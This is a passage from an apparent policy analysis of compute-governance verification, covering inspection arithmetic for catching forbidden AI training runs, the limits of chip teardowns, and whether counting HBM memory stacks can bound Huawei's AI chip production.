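Shavit's scheme uses the same arithmetic to catch a forbidden training run. There *q* is the share of an owner's chips that the run would need, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip has recorded evidence of it. For a run of about 10^25 operations, hidden among 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, a 90% chance of detection within a month takes roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that requires about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Finding out who made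 a country's chips takes far fewer inspections, because a foundry that matters will have made a large share of them.

Random teardowns can test whether declared chips are what the party says they are, but inspectors can sample only from the list they have. Taking more samples therefore can't reveal chips or wafers that the party never declared.

### Counting finished chips, or their memory

Counting finished chips by TPP misses bare dies, and even finished chips are hard to find. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large AI computer systems and estimated that these held only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Research based on company sales covers more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China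 without naming an owner. A treaty with declarations and inspectors would do better, but these figures show how little outsiders could check without them.

Counting HBM partly closes the gap, because the supply of stacks limits how many stored dies can become chips, whichever foundry made them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at scale, so inspectors could examine three sets of records outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei imported enough HBM for 2.6 million dies, and that estimate alone would have given an analyst a fair idea of the size of the problem, even without knowing about Sophgo.

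However, reports that Samsung's HBM reached Huawei through other firms suggest that proxies buy memory too. CXMT's production inside China would need separate inspections, and a memory count would miss any AI chip that doesn't use HBM, possibly including the Ascend 950PR.

Estimating compute from memory stacks also requires knowing which chip they are attached to. The original Ascend 910 delivers about 1,000 TPP per stack, the top 910B 1,600, and Nvidia's H100, which has five stacks, roughly 3,200 per stack. A country with a fixed stock of memory could therefore double or triple its compute by attaching that memory to better dies, so the count would again depend on the process node.

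HBM is more useful as a check on a declared stock of dies, because the smaller of the two supplies limits how many chips a party can add quickly. By the estimates above, Huawei began 2026 with at most 400,000 TSMC dies and about 2.8 million imported HBM stacks, enough for 700,000 compute dies. If inspectors had confirmed both numbers and then seen Huawei use all the memory in 910Cs, they would have known that at least 300,000 of the dies came from SMIC.
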